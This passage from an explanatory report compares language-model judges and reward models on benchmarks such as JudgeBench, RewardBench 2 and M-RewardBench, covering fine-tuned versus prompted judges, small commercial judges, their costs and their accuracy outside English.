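The method puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since every pair contains a mistake it made. The researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to measure this effect. Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Sonnet's.

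In the table, a verdict counts if it is right in both orders, or right in one and a tie in the other.

| Judge | Score | Inconsistent between orders |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.1% | 29.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
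| Skywork-Critic-70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 40.9% | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.6% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 64.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 73.1% | – |
| o3-mini (high), prompted | 80.9% | – |

A judge that picks A or B at random is right in both orders only 25% of the time, so the paper is too harsh when it sets the baseline at 50% and describes most of the fine-tuned judges as worse than random guessing. JudgeLM-7B did about as well as random guessing, and most of the others did somewhat better. PandaLM scored below 25% mainly because it called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens, so the researchers often had to cut off the beginning of the answers.

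The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that scalar reward models generally outperform judges that generate text. Skywork-Critic-8B was about as accurate as a scalar model from the same company, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, although their reported scores were 53.4% and 62.3%. The scores aren't comparable because the judge had to be right in both orders, while a scalar model would get 50% by guessing. Skywork-Critic never called a tie or gave an unusable verdict, so whenever its verdict changed with the order, it was right in exactly one of the two. This happened on 18.9% of pairs, so its average accuracy in a single order was 53.4 + 18.9/2, or 62.9%.

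(Liu and colleagues' comparison of scalar models gave o3-mini 86.2 on JudgeBench, not 80.9. That figure is the plain average of the four subjects, so the 42 coding pairs count as much as the 154 knowledge pairs.)

A judge's own ability to answer the questions seems to limit its score. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two rates differ much more within individual subjects. Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, and GPT-4o was better at judging maths answers than at solving maths problems. Still, examples of good grading probably can't teach an 8B model to solve a contest problem, which would explain why reasoning models lead the table.

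### JudgeBench scores in 2026

General models have become much better at this test. In March and April 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them as prompted judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences.

| Model, prompted | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
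| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open weights) | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (open weights) | 64.5% | 81.0% |

These JudgeBench scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because each model judged each pair once and the percentages leave out ties. GPT-4o gained 10 points from the change of method and prompt.

The percentages for the top two models may slightly overstate their accuracy. The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If the right answer is listed first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks one of the two answers and is right 96.4% of the time should have a kappa of about 0.93. Gemini's is 0.841, which suggests that it called a tie or gave no usable verdict on about 5% of the pairs. If those count as errors, Gemini's accuracy drops to about 92% and Opus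 4.6's to about 94%.

On MT-Bench, by contrast, only 4 points separate Qwen3-8B from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two people agree on about 81% of such comparisons when neither calls a tie, which limits how far a better judge can pull ahead. A team that grades ordinary chat may gain very little from a frontier model or from special training. A good MT-Bench score is also weak evidence of how well a judge will grade harder material. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

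### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable published results for trained judges. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of these prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five domains, the judge must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

- **Factuality:** three responses contain factual errors. The label depends on two language models agreeing about which responses are accurate.
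- **Precise instruction following:** three responses break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". A program checks this.
- **Maths:** three responses reach the wrong answer. For a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, one of them states that 80° is greater than 90°. The researchers verified every example by hand.
- **Safety:** in most cases the right response declines a request and the other three comply.
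- **Focus:** three responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, as in LLMBar.
- **Ties:** the question has several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The judge should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

In the published table, Skywork-Reward-V2 is a scalar model and LMUnit is a fine-tuned judge from Contextual AI. The other two are general models that were only prompted.

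| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | LMUnit 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 183 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
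| Average of domains | – | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

An 8B model with no written reasoning beat two of the strongest proprietary models of the time, even though Malik and colleagues reported the better of two prompting methods for each general model. In maths, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Skywork by 12 points and LMUnit by 17, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 85.2, also beats both. Claude Opus 4 does not beat both, so not every frontier model has this advantage.

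The overall lead depends heavily on Focus. Without that domain, Skywork's average is 81.3, Gemini's 79.3 and LMUnit's 79.1, so LMUnit no longer leads Gemini. Judge training data also often includes answers to altered prompts, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, so the trained models may have had a lot of practice at spotting them. That skill is real, but narrower than the average suggests. The same researchers also trained policies with some of their reward models and found that a high score doesn't guarantee good results in reinforcement learning.

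Comparing scores across papers requires care here too. *Open Rubric System* (2026) replaces the choice among four responses with pairwise comparisons in both orders, and counts a win only if the right response beats all the others. A judge could get quite different scores under the two methods.

### Against its own base model

A fine-tuned judge usually does better than its own base model. The table compares the JudgeBench scores of three judges with those of their base models. The results for FARE-20B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B come from Xu and colleagues. Every score is based on showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders, but the prompts differ.

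| Fine-tuned judge | Score | Own base model | Newer general model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 7.4% (Mistral-7B) | 40.9% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 53.4% | 40.9% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 52.3% (Qwen3-8B) |
| FARE-20B | 64.3% | 59.4% (gpt-oss-20B) | – |

(An appendix to *JudgeBench* gives Prometheus 2 7B 38.3% in this comparison, but that is its score on the knowledge questions alone.)

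Prometheus 2's huge gain comes mostly from fixing how its base model, Mistral-7B, gave verdicts. With the simpler of two prompts, Mistral-7B chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts, and a judge that always chooses the first answer can never be right in both orders. With the other prompt, it called a tie 618 times and scored 6.6%. Training gave Prometheus 2 a usable way of answering, but we can't tell from the table how much it also improved the model's judgment.

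Fine-tuning tends to help less when the base model is already competent. Skywork's training added 12.6 points to the 8B Llama and 5.1 to the 70B version. Gains also depend on the training recipe. In *RM-OPD* (2026), prompted Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.3 over 16 test sets, while two judges built on it, JudgeLRM and RISE-Judge, averaged 67.4 and 74.1. JudgeLRM scored lower than the prompted model on one of the test sets, 64.4 to 67.7, possibly because its training data, taken from JudgeLM in 2023, did not prepare it for this material.

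### Against a newer general model of similar size

Older fine-tuned judges often do worse than prompted frontier models. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general models and five specialised ones, including Prometheus 2 7B. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on 534 items, all labelled by one person. The items covered eight categories, such as whether a response is harmful, leaks personal information or damages a brand.

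The researchers narrowed the 37 models down to twelve in stages. Seven couldn't reliably produce the required format, and most of the others were too inaccurate or too slow, or had content filters that blocked the test material. Of the remaining twelve, GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but several open models with 32 billion parameters or more also did well, as did Qwen2.5 14B.

Prometheus 2 scored below Qwen2.5 7B in every category except personal information. The researchers suggest that the yes-or-no format was new to it and that it lacked the reference answers it relies on. They also tried their own prompts, but its output was so erratic that they went back to the prompt its developers supply. These are reasonable explanations for the low scores, but a user with a yes-or-no question would have the same problems.

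The study doesn't show that fine-tuning made Prometheus 2 worse. Its base model, Mistral 7B, also fell short of the study's minimum F1 score of 0.85 for small models. Qwen2.5 came out about a year after Mistral 7B, and the newer base may explain most of the gap.

Better training data can outweigh the disadvantage of an older base model. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) compared Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, built on Llama 3.1, with two newer general models on the same items.

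| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Qwen3-8B, prompted | Qwen3-32B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 87.6% | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| RM-Bench | 92.3% | 67.6% | 72.6% |
| JudgeBench | 76.4% | 61.1% | 61.5% |

The study fixed its methods before scoring any test item, which rules out some kinds of selective reporting. But both Qwen models had to answer in at most 64 tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and reasoning is what improves prompted models most on JudgeBench. Nandakishore had also picked the Skywork model because it was the best of its size on RewardBench 2, so the first row favours it. The JudgeBench row is the fairest of the three. It supports using a trained scalar model when answers have to be fast, but it doesn't show that an 8B reward model beats a 32B model that is allowed to reason.

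### Against the best proprietary models

Skywork scores 76.4% on JudgeBench, about 19 points below the scores Norman and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would score 50% in both studies. The studies used different prompts and may not have used exactly the same pairs, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

General open-weight models are now the stronger open alternative on many tasks, and their distance from the proprietary models varies widely:

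- **Agents' plans.** In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human labels on 92.2% of 720 samples, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B on 89.6%.
- **Separate criteria.** On the English part of *PRIMEAPE* (2026), where judges compare responses on five criteria, Qwen3-32B had an F1 score of 41.5, between Gemini 2.5 Pro (42.5) and GPT-5 (39.9). None of them did well. Always giving the most common label would have been right 65.4% of the time, more often than any of the judges.
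- **Errors in reasoning.** The gap is much wider in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), where judges look for faulty steps in solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, and the open-weight models between roughly 50 and 70.
- **Long conversations.** *RankJudge* (2026) rates judges on the Elo scale used in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1959 points, GPT-5.5 1867 and the open-weight Gemma-4-31B 1695, at less than a tenth of Gemini's price. Claude Opus 4.7 had only 1510, so a strong general model isn't always a strong judge.

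### When specialised training pays

Fine-tuning helps most clearly when the task is narrow and unlike ordinary chat. On decisions about tool use, for example, FARE-20B scored 15 points higher than its base model. In Biskupski and Kleber's study, the safety filter Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories it was designed for, but it can't grade anything else.

Fine-tuning a judge is not worthwhile when grading an answer requires solving a hard problem, because a stronger general model will usually do better. If a reference answer exists, adding it to the prompt may help more than changing the judge. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with people fell from 92.2% to 80.8% without the reference. That 11.4-point drop is more than four times its lead over Qwen3.5.

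Before training a judge, a team should test the newest general open-weight model it can afford on a few hundred of its own labelled examples, showing each pair of answers in both orders. It should then compare the finished judge with both that model and the judge's base model. Prometheus 2 7B scored 27 points higher than its base model on JudgeBench, but still lower than a Llama model with no judge training that came out a few months later.

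## What do small commercial judges offer?

Small commercial judges offer cheap, fast grading against a customer's own criteria, and some can run on a single consumer graphics card. Most earlier judges came from universities and large laboratories, which used them to compare language models. From late 2024, smaller companies released judges for businesses that wanted to check their own AI products, such as a chatbot that answers customers from a help manual. A judge can also act as a guardrail, which has to be fast because it checks each response before the user sees it.

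The details below come from the companies' own reports: Flow AI's *Flow Judge*, Patronus AI's *GLIDER* (Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues, 2024), Contextual AI's *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024), and *Atla Selene Mini* (2025). Atla also sold a larger judge, Selene 1.

| Judge | First released | Parameters | Base model | Training data | What the company released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
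| Flow Judge | September 2024 | 3.8B | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,594 synthetic examples | Weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| GLIDER | December 2024 | 3.8B | Phi-3.5-mini | About 107,000 synthetic examples and parts of eight existing data sets | Weights |
| LMUnit | December 2024 | 8B and 70B | Llama 3.1 | About 61,000 pairs and 23,000 single responses | Code, under the MIT licence |
| Selene Mini | January 2025 | 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 577,000 examples from 16 public data sets | Weights, then an API |
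| Selene 1 | February 2025 | 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Same recipe as Selene Mini | An API, then weights |

The two 70B models aren't small, but they belong to the same product lines. Training the small ones took little computing time. GLIDER's final run took about 5 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and Selene Mini's took 16 hours.

### How the companies made their training data

Flow AI's method resembles Prometheus's but has a better way of labelling. The company began with 31 criteria and a rubric for each on three scales (pass or fail, 1 to 3, and 1 to 5). Language models adapted these to 14 fields, such as law and travel, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an example for each possible score. Prometheus's developers used the intended score as the label, but Flow AI had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the finished responses, combined their scores, and discarded examples on which they gave opposite verdicts.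 Weaker responses tended to be shorter, so the company had a model lengthen them, usually by 20 to 40 words, to reduce length bias.

Patronus used an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to write GLIDER's training examples, which cover 183 criteria in 685 fields. GLIDER's distinctive feature is its highlights, a list of the words in the graded text that most influenced the verdict. In one test, a source document wrongly names George RR Martin as the author of Harry Potter, the response names JK Rowling, and the rubric asks whether the response follows the document. GLIDER correctly finds that the response doesn't, and highlights both names. When Deshpande and colleagues trained a version without highlights, its average correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.534 to 0.480. They warn that the highlights sometimes come from the prompt instead of the response.

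Atla started from public data sets with known verdicts. For each example, it had a model write one critique for the right verdict and another for a wrong one, then trained the judge on these pairs with DPO. In one example, the response being graded is an author's note that is supposed to be funny but contains no jokes and admits that the writer doesn't know how to be humorous. The critique for the right verdict gives it a 1, while the other praises its "light-hearted tone" and gives it a 3. Both critiques argue for a verdict fixed in advance, like the o1-preview explanations that lowered a judge's accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

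### Scoring one unit test at a time

In software, a unit test checks one small part of a program. LMUnit applies the idea to text by scoring a response against a single question. If a user asks how linking medical records to data analysis improves patient care, one test might check whether the response covers privacy, and another whether it explains what problem a particular government plan was meant to solve. A developer can then see which test the response failed.

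LMUnit's output layer gives a probability to each whole-number score *k* from 0 to 6, and the final score is the weighted average:

ŷ = Σ k · P(k)

If the model gives a 20% probability to a score of 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the weighted average is 4.1. This carries more information than the most likely score, 4, and makes ties less common.

The training loss is the sum of the usual next-word loss, the squared error (y − ŷ)² between a known score y and the model's score ŷ, and a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs. If the known score in the example is 5, the squared error is 0.81.

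For the 8B model, almost all of the gain came from the squared error, though Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit the combination of losses. Adding the squared error to the next-word loss raised the average over six benchmarks from 74.6 to 77.8, and then adding the pair loss lowered it slightly to 77.4. The 70B model's three averages were within a point of each other.

LMUnit can write its reasons before it scores, but doing so makes it slower and less accurate. With written reasons, the 70B model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.6% to 83.8%, and further training on good and bad reasons recovered only 1.6 points. Training on reasons did no harm, and may have helped a little, as long as the model didn't have to write them when grading.

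Splitting quality into several tests didn't improve accuracy by itself either. On RewardBench, one overall test scored 91.6%, and an equally weighted average of several general tests scored 90.5%. Tests written for each question did much worse. The paper's best figure, 93.5%, uses weights the researchers fitted on half of RewardBench, which they compare to tuning on the test set.

The stronger case for unit tests is that they help developers find problems. Sixteen researchers and engineers used LMUnit for a day or two alongside an ordinary prompted judge. On average, they reported 7.4 types of error with LMUnit and 3.2 with the other judge, though the study doesn't establish how many of the reported errors were real.

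### The companies' own results

Every small judge with a published comparison beat its base model. The Flow Judge figure in the second row comes from Patronus, a competitor, so it is the most independent result in the table.

| Judge | Test | Base model, prompted | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Judge | Accuracy on HaluEval | 78.8% | 85.4% |
| Flow Judge, tested by Patronus | Average correlation on seven scoring tests | 0.328 | 0.422 |
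| GLIDER | Same seven tests | 0.328 | 0.534 |
| Selene Mini | Average of 11 benchmarks, by type of task | 0.660 | 0.756 |

Larger general models usually did at least as well without judge training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.4% on HaluEval, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.536 on Patronus's seven tests, and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.782 on Atla's benchmarks. GLIDER, with 3.8 billion parameters, nearly matched a 70B model, which is still useful to a company that can't run the larger one.

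Flow Judge's results also show where a small judge can fail. RAGTruth tests whether a response sticks to its source material. When the source was structured data in JSON format, Flow Judge passed only 24.9% of the faithful responses, and its F1 score was 0.341, compared with 0.525 for its base model. Flow AI had expected trouble with these inputs because the training data contained none like them. On the question-answering part, Mistral Nemo had an F1 score of 0.900 while apparently passing nearly everything, so Flow Judge's score of 0.894 is weak evidence that it can tell faithful responses from unfaithful ones.

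Patronus's best-known claim is that GLIDER beat GPT-4o on FLASK, with a correlation of 0.615 against 0.610. That difference is smaller than GLIDER's own reported margin of 0.01. It also depends on who measured it, since *Atla Selene Mini* reports 0.690 for GPT-4o on the same benchmark. The gap between the two reports is wider for GPT-4o-mini on BiGGen Bench, a set of tasks with detailed rubrics. Patronus reports a correlation of 0.231 and Atla reports 0.605, although both name the same version of the model. Differences in prompts or in the handling of unreadable answers could explain this, and a buyer shouldn't rank judges by combining the two tables.

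Patronus also reports 91% agreement between GLIDER and people. Three annotators reviewed GLIDER's output on 100 examples and marked whether the score was correct. This is an easier test than having people score the responses independently, because a plausible explanation can persuade annotators to accept the score.

Atla's claim that Selene Mini was the best judge of its size rests on an average score of 0.756 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 0.749 for Salesforce's 8B SFR-Judge. SFR-Judge won on seven of the 11. Selene Mini's higher average comes mainly from FLASK, where it scored 0.613 to SFR-Judge's 0.520, and without FLASK the two averages are level. Atla copied SFR-Judge's scores from Salesforce's paper, which reported the better of two answer orders on most pairwise tests, so the comparison may be unfair to Selene Mini. Selene Mini beat its base model by 10 points on data labelled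 by medical experts and by 5 points on data labelled by financial experts. An early version also came first in Judge Arena, a public voting site that Atla had helped to build.

Atla's *Frontier AI needs frontier evaluators. Meet Selene* (2025) claims that Selene 1 has a higher average score than o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the same 11 benchmarks. Atla limited the reasoning models to 2,048 output tokens, which may have cut off some of their longer judgments. The benchmarks also contain few hard problems like those in JudgeBench, where reasoning helps most.

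(LMUnit's high score on RewardBench 2 belongs to a later 72B version, so it isn't evidence about small judges.)

### What 100,000 judgments cost

A model with 3.8 billion parameters takes up about 7.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Flow AI also offers a compressed version and recommends a graphics card with at least 4 gigabytes of memory. Haystack's *Integration* page includes a way to run Flow Judge on a Mac.

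On one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, Flow Judge graded 10,000 HaluEval items in 21 minutes and 46 seconds. The compressed version took 18 minutes and 35 seconds and was almost as accurate. The reported speeds imply an average of about 770 input tokens and 136 output tokens per item, so each critique was a short paragraph. A fixed rubric helps keep critiques short because the judge doesn't have to work out what to grade. GLIDER can grade several criteria in one call, so it doesn't have to process the same text again for each one.

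The table applies those token counts to 100,000 judgments. The Atla prices are the last ones listed in Atla's *Selene* and don't account for free credits. The other two prices are assumptions.

| Option | Price | Cost of 100,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Selene 1 through Atla's API | $10 per 1,000 calls | $1,000 |
| Selene Mini through Atla's API | $3 per 1,000 calls | $300 |
| General model through an API | $1 per million input tokens, $5 per million output tokens | About $145 |
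| Flow Judge on a rented graphics card | $1 per hour | About $4 |

At these prices, a general model costs half as much as Selene Mini. But Atla charged per call, so Selene Mini becomes cheaper once the input exceeds about 2,300 tokens. Selene Mini would also be cheaper than a general model that reasoned for 1,000 tokens per judgment, which would cost about $577.

Running a judge locally is by far the cheapest option, although the $4 excludes staff time and holds only if the card is always busy. Most of the saving comes from the model's small size. Phi-3.5-mini without fine-tuning would cost about the same to run as Flow Judge, so the benefit of fine-tuning is better accuracy at that price.

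### What became of the products

Atla's judges drew tens of thousands of downloads, but the company seems not to have built a lasting business on them. Atla's *Selene Mini* (2025) reported over 30,000 downloads by April 2025, and a later profile on the website of Y Combinator, an Atla investor, put the total for both Selene models above 60,000. By then, Atla was promoting software that monitors AI agents and detects their errors. Y Combinator's directory entry, *Atla*, now lists the company as inactive, without a date or reason.

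Atla had also published Selene 1's weights, so customers can keep using the judge without Atla's API. Few new users seem interested, though. In July 2026, Atla's download page, *Selene 1 Llama 3.3 70B*, showed 181 downloads in the previous month.

Flow AI had not replaced *Flow-Judge-v0.1* on its site by September 2026, two years after release. *Phi-4 as an LLM Evaluator* (Vaahtio, 2025), published four months after that release, described the company's tests of a newer general model as a judge. Contextual AI kept working on LMUnit for longer and added RewardBench 2 results to its paper in 2025.

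Buyers probably moved mostly to general models, but the evidence is software companies' instructions to developers, not sales data. In a 2026 guide from Elastic, which sells search software, a small Claude model answers questions and a stronger one grades the answers. In an example from Mistral AI's *Judges*, a general model is prompted to return only a whole number from 0 to 5. Developers can therefore get short, cheap verdicts without a specialised judge.

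Many of these tools now return labels. Mistral AI offers some judges that choose a category and others that give a score. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends pass-or-fail labels because models tend to give middling or generous scores. Atla, however, had found in more than 100 interviews that users preferred scores because scores could show how serious a problem was.

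Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is sold specifically for this kind of work. The company calls it a decision model, meaning it classifies and scores but doesn't write text. According to Arize's *Jev-as-a-judge*, a developer sends the material with a list of questions. The answer to each question can be true or false, one of up to 255 options, or a position on a scale of up to 10 levels. Jev answers them all in one call, with a confidence figure for each true-or-false answer or choice, but gives no reasons.

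Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI products, offers Jev alongside ordinary prompted judges and labels the feature experimental. In Arize's example, Jev gives 69% confidence that a response resolved the user's request. A team could send such doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model, as in CascadedEval, but it should first use its own labelled examples to check that the confidence figures are reliable.

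## How well do judges work in other languages and specialised fields?

Judges tend to be less accurate outside English, especially in languages with little training text. Most judge training data is English chat, so a judge grading Hindi letters or medical advice depends heavily on its base model's original training. Training judges on other languages helps, but newer general models judge well in many languages without it. Specialised training has produced clearer gains on narrow tasks, such as grading literary translations.

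### How much accuracy judges lose outside English

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured the loss in other languages in *M-RewardBench*, using Google Translate to put about 2,900 RewardBench pairs into 23 languages. They removed pairs that only work in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Prompted general models scored 3% lower on average than in English, and the worst lost 6%. Scalar reward models lost more than 8% on average and over 13% at worst, as did models trained with DPO, whose output probabilities can also serve as a reward.

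The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Model | Type | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompted | French, 77.6% | Korean, 73.2% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Score only | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Score only | Portuguese, 75.2% | Hindi, 56.3% |

Some of the loss may come from the translations. Scores rose by 1% to 3% when the researchers switched from a weaker translation system to Google's, which is a lot compared with the 3% average loss for general models. Native speakers who checked a sample of the labels at first agreed with 80.0% in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian, and with 94% to 98% after revisions. Many of the disagreements were about safety, where an annotator had preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The researchers settled these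 by talking to the annotators, so agreement rose partly because the annotators accepted the benchmark's rule.

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) relies less on translation. Its main test has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, including Basque and Swahili, and some of its tasks have no English equivalent. In one of these, GPT-4o created the worse response by inserting words from another language into a good answer. Across 12 judges and reward models, accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on questions about spelling and sound, and 18.4% lower on safety. The safety figure is harder to interpret because eight of the 12 scored below 50% on safety overall. They often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request, which may have little to do with language.

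In maths, the judges did better in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think this is because the Qwen model that wrote the solutions made less convincing mistakes in those languages, which made the mistakes easier to spot.

They also tested whether judges give the same work the same score in different languages. The judge grades a reading exercise and a scrambled version of it in 122 languages. If Δ_i is the gap between the average scores of the good and scrambled versions in language *i*, and Δ_max is the largest gap in any of the N languages, the consistency index is

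LCI = (1/N) · Σ Δ_i / Δ_max

A judge with gaps of 4, 3 and 1 in three languages would score (1 + 0.75 + 0.25)/3 = 0.67. The proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, and the open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. In low-resource languages, they gave good exercises lower scores and bad ones higher scores.

The larger Prometheus 2 gave one exercise a 5 in English and a 1 in Malayalam, where its critique called the question "disconnected from the passage". It gave a scrambled exercise a 1 in English and a 5 in Amharic, where it praised the passage for supporting the question. Anyone who read only the English critiques would have no reason to doubt them. Son and colleagues didn't test Mixtral, the base model for this judge, so the fault may not come from the judge training.

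### M-Prometheus

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended the Prometheus recipe to other languages. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the English data from Prometheus 2 and on new data in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. For each new language, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote material for 10,000 single-response examples and 10,000 pairs of responses. It also wrote 80,000 translations of varying quality across eight language pairs. As in the original Prometheus, the label is the score the teacher model aimed for, and no expert graded the finished text.

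The rubrics and critiques stay in English. The researchers tried translated critiques, but the results were poor.

The table's literary translation column gives each judge's correlation with student annotators' rankings of translated book excerpts. The last column shows how much each judge improved another model's answers by choosing among them.

| Judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Literary translation | Win rate after selection |
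|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 57.9% | 66.7% | 0.154 | 54.3% |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 63.8% | 68.3% | 0.408 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 66.1% | 78.0% | 0.177 | 55.9% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 69.7% | 77.5% | 0.435 | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 68.2% | 80.8% | 0.311 | 54.6% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 0.479 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.9% | 85.8% | 0.394 | – |

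M-Prometheus's training helped most with literary translation, where even the 3B judge beat GPT-4o. On M-RewardBench, the 7B and 14B judges scored slightly below their base models. The base models were better at judging chat, while M-Prometheus was better on safety, linguistics and mixed languages. A team that grades ordinary chat in French or Hindi may therefore gain nothing from the 7B or 14B version.

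#### Translated or native data?

Translating existing English data would be cheaper than generating new data in each language. To compare the two approaches, Pombal and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on Prometheus 2's English data, adding different material for each version.

| Added data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Literary translation | Win rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
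| None | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.284 | 61.4% |
| Translated, 3 languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 0.222 | 66.5% |
| Native, 3 languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 0.316 | 68.7% |
| Native, 5 languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 0.337 | 66.1% |
| Graded translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 0.422 | 59.7% |

Judges trained on native data scored higher than those trained on translated data on every test except M-RewardBench, which is itself translated. This is weaker evidence than Pombal and colleagues suggest when they call native data crucial, because Claude wrote the native examples and GPT-4 wrote the originals of the translated ones, so the teacher model changed along with the method. Native data in three languages also raised the MM-Eval score by only 0.2 points over English data alone. The base model mattered far more. With the same English data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.6 points higher on M-RewardBench than Mistral-7B, the base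 of the smaller Prometheus 2.

#### Using the judge to select outputs

For the selection test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote 30 answers to each of 500 prompts in French, Chinese and Hindi. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the top-scoring answer to each prompt, breaking ties at random. Llama 3.3 70B then graded the selected answers, and the researchers converted its grades into a win rate against Qwen's ordinary answers, on which a judge that chose at random would get 50%.

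M-Prometheus 7B reached 66.4%, compared with 55.9% for its base model. Training on English data alone gave 61.4%, about half of that gain. Translated data added another 5 points, and native data 7. Even the 14B base model did poorly when prompted to judge, possibly because it gave most answers the same score, which would make its choices almost random.

### Chinese–English judges

Several teams have trained judges for Chinese and English. In *Praetor*, Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 947,000 grading examples in the two languages. Language models wrote the responses, the critiques, and a separate set of criteria for each question. The researchers kept an example only if two models gave it the same score. Human reviewers rated samples of the data 2.75 out of 3 for quality.

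Praetor was compared with CompassJudger-1, which has the same base model, and with a smaller bilingual version of Auto-J. A verdict counts as correct only if it is right with the two responses shown in either order.

| Judge | Auto-J's test in Chinese | Average of six tests | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 42.5% | 50.9% | 63.5% |
| Auto-J bilingual, 6B | 50.0% | 53.4% | 72.2% |
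| CompassJudger-1, 7B | 52.0% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Praetor, 7B | 50.8% | 65.7% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 50.7% | 65.1% | 79.3% |

Praetor's one-point lead over CompassJudger depends on a test that Praetor's developers built. Without that test, Praetor, CompassJudger and GPT-4o mini all average about 64%. That is a good score for two 7B judges, and far better than their base model's.

Most of the improvement comes from more consistent verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B and Praetor were both right about 80% of the time when they gave the same verdict in both orders, but Praetor was consistent on many more pairs. Leng and colleagues added a reversed copy of every training pair, as JudgeLM's developers did. Without those copies, consistency fell from 82.2% to 74.1%.

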